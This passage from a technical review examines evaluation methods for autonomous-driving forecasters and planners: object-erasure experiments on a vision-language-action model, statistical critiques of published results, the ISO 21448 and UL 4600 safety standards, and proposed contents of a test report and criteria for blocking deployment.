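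Wang and colleagues report a non-significant rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score across seven planners, but the values in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.79 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Closed-loop tests are also limited, because a collision is weak evidence about the car's planner if the simulated drivers fail to react to the car. When Schofield and colleagues replayed the car's recorded path in TrafficBots V1.5, the simulation became noticeably less realistic in 24.8% of scenes.

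### Erasing objects from the camera image

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that combines camera images with language-based reasoning and outputs a path. A camera-based planner has no list of neighbours to delete from, so they edited the images instead.

The researchers chose 210 crowded frames from nuScenes, each with 6 to 32 detected objects. An image generator erased one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background, which produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The model generated several paths for each image, which the researchers averaged into one. The average deviation (AD) is the mean distance between the averaged paths before and after the edit. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

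| Erased object | Number | Mean AD | Mean shift of endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 1.89 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 1.45 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 1.42 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 1.40 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.98 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.76 m |

Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Erasing a red light moved the model's path by 0.76 m on average, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, although the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. In one frame, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the true one in 49.3% of cases. Roelofs and colleagues found something similar when they deleted agents from a predictor's input.

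The paper reports no placebo edit, such as erasing patches of empty road or sky, to measure how far the path moves because of the editing and random sampling alone. Without that baseline, an average shift of 0.28 m for an umbrella, or 0.54 m for a fire hydrant, could be a real response or mostly noise.

The claim that one object usually dominates a scene also lacks a baseline. On average, the largest shift in a frame was 2.43 standard deviations above that frame's mean. But each frame contains about 15 objects, and the largest of 15 random values from a skewed distribution is often that far above the mean. For an exponential distribution, the expected distance is about 2.3 standard deviations.

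The ranking of objects varied greatly between seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. If 15 objects were ranked at random, about 20% of the top three would stay there from one run to another, and about 4% across all three runs. The rankings therefore contain some information, but not enough to identify the most important object from a single run. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but sampling noise could produce the same instability.

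The researchers also gave Alpamayo 1 unusual input. They blacked out every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, which did not show how the other road users were moving. The experiment therefore tests the model's response to an object's presence, not to its past movement. Erasing one object at a time can also miss redundant cues, such as two red lights at the same junction.

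### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its intended function is inadequate, such as when a predictor fails to account for the van on the pavement. Under the standard, developers should look for conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones they did not anticipate, and set criteria for when the remaining risk is acceptable.

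UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Neither standard sets a maximum forecast error or prescribes a test of which inputs a predictor relies on. A developer who claims that the car responds in time to pedestrians who are avoiding obstacles therefore has to choose suitable evidence, and a low average error on a public benchmark would only weakly support that claim.

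### What a test report should contain

Published evidence can be limited even for a model that is about to go into cars. *TuringPAI* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a driving model scheduled for the company's vehicles. It reports that the model's ADE and FDE are within 1.2% of those of a version that processes more image data, and that the two score similarly in XPeng's own simulator. These figures don't show which road users the planned path depends on, though XPeng may have further evidence.

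A useful report would identify the exact trained model, the planner it works with and the rule for choosing which neighbours it receives. It would then give:

- the error with all neighbours and with none, for ordinary scenes and separately for interactive ones;
- the change in the forecast and in the planned braking when irrelevant agents are deleted, with random agents as a control;
- the pass rate for planted neighbours at each distance and direction of movement;
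- collisions and progress in closed-loop driving, with a note on whether the other traffic could react;
- the variation between repeated forecasts and between training runs.

Tests should report progress alongside collisions, because a planner can avoid collisions by driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners on NAVSIM, and SafeDrive had the best collision score. But it came fifth on Bench2Drive, which they attribute to penalties for slow driving. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, notes that replaying a recording can't reveal this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

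Three results should block use until the developer has fixed the cause or restricted where the vehicle operates:

1. **The forecast runs through an obvious obstacle when the target has time to avoid it.** The acceptable failure rate has to be set in advance, and it determines the size of the test. If a model passes all of n independent scenes, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Passing 300 scenes therefore supports a claim of less than 1%, and a claim of less than 0.1% needs 3,000.
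2. **An irrelevant agent causes hard braking.** A reasonable limit is 3 m/s² of braking that disappears when the agent is deleted. A small shift in the forecast that leaves the vehicle's plan unchanged is not a reason to block use.
3. **The evidence comes from a different model or planner.** After retraining, the model may rely on different neighbours, and the results in nuPlan show that changing the planner can reverse which predictor drives better.

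A sound model can score near zero for social interaction on a dataset of people walking in straight lines, and some neighbours can raise its error in individual scenes. Neither result by itself should block a model's use.

The limits should depend on the machine. A delivery robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops within 0.5 m, so it can often wait until a pedestrian has visibly turned. A car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop even when braking at 5 m/s², so it depends much more on a forecast that anticipates the turn.
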